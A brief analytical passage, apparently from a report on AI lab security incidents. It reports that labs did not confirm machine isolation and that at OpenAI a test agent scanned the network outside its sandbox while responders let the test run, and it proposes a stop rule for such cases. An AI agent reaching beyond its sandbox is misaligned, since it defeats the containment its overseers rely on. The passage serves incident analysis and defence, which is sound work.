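The specialists' argument is weaker on whether anyone would have put the ordinary controls in place. Anthropic and Irregular both knew how to isolate a machine, but neither checked that they had done so. At OpenAI, the monitoring worked on 27 June and the responders correctly identified the test as the source, but they let it continue. If a threat model had listed the company's own test agent as a possible intruder, the responders could have had a rule to follow, such as stopping any test whose agent scans the network outside its sandbox.
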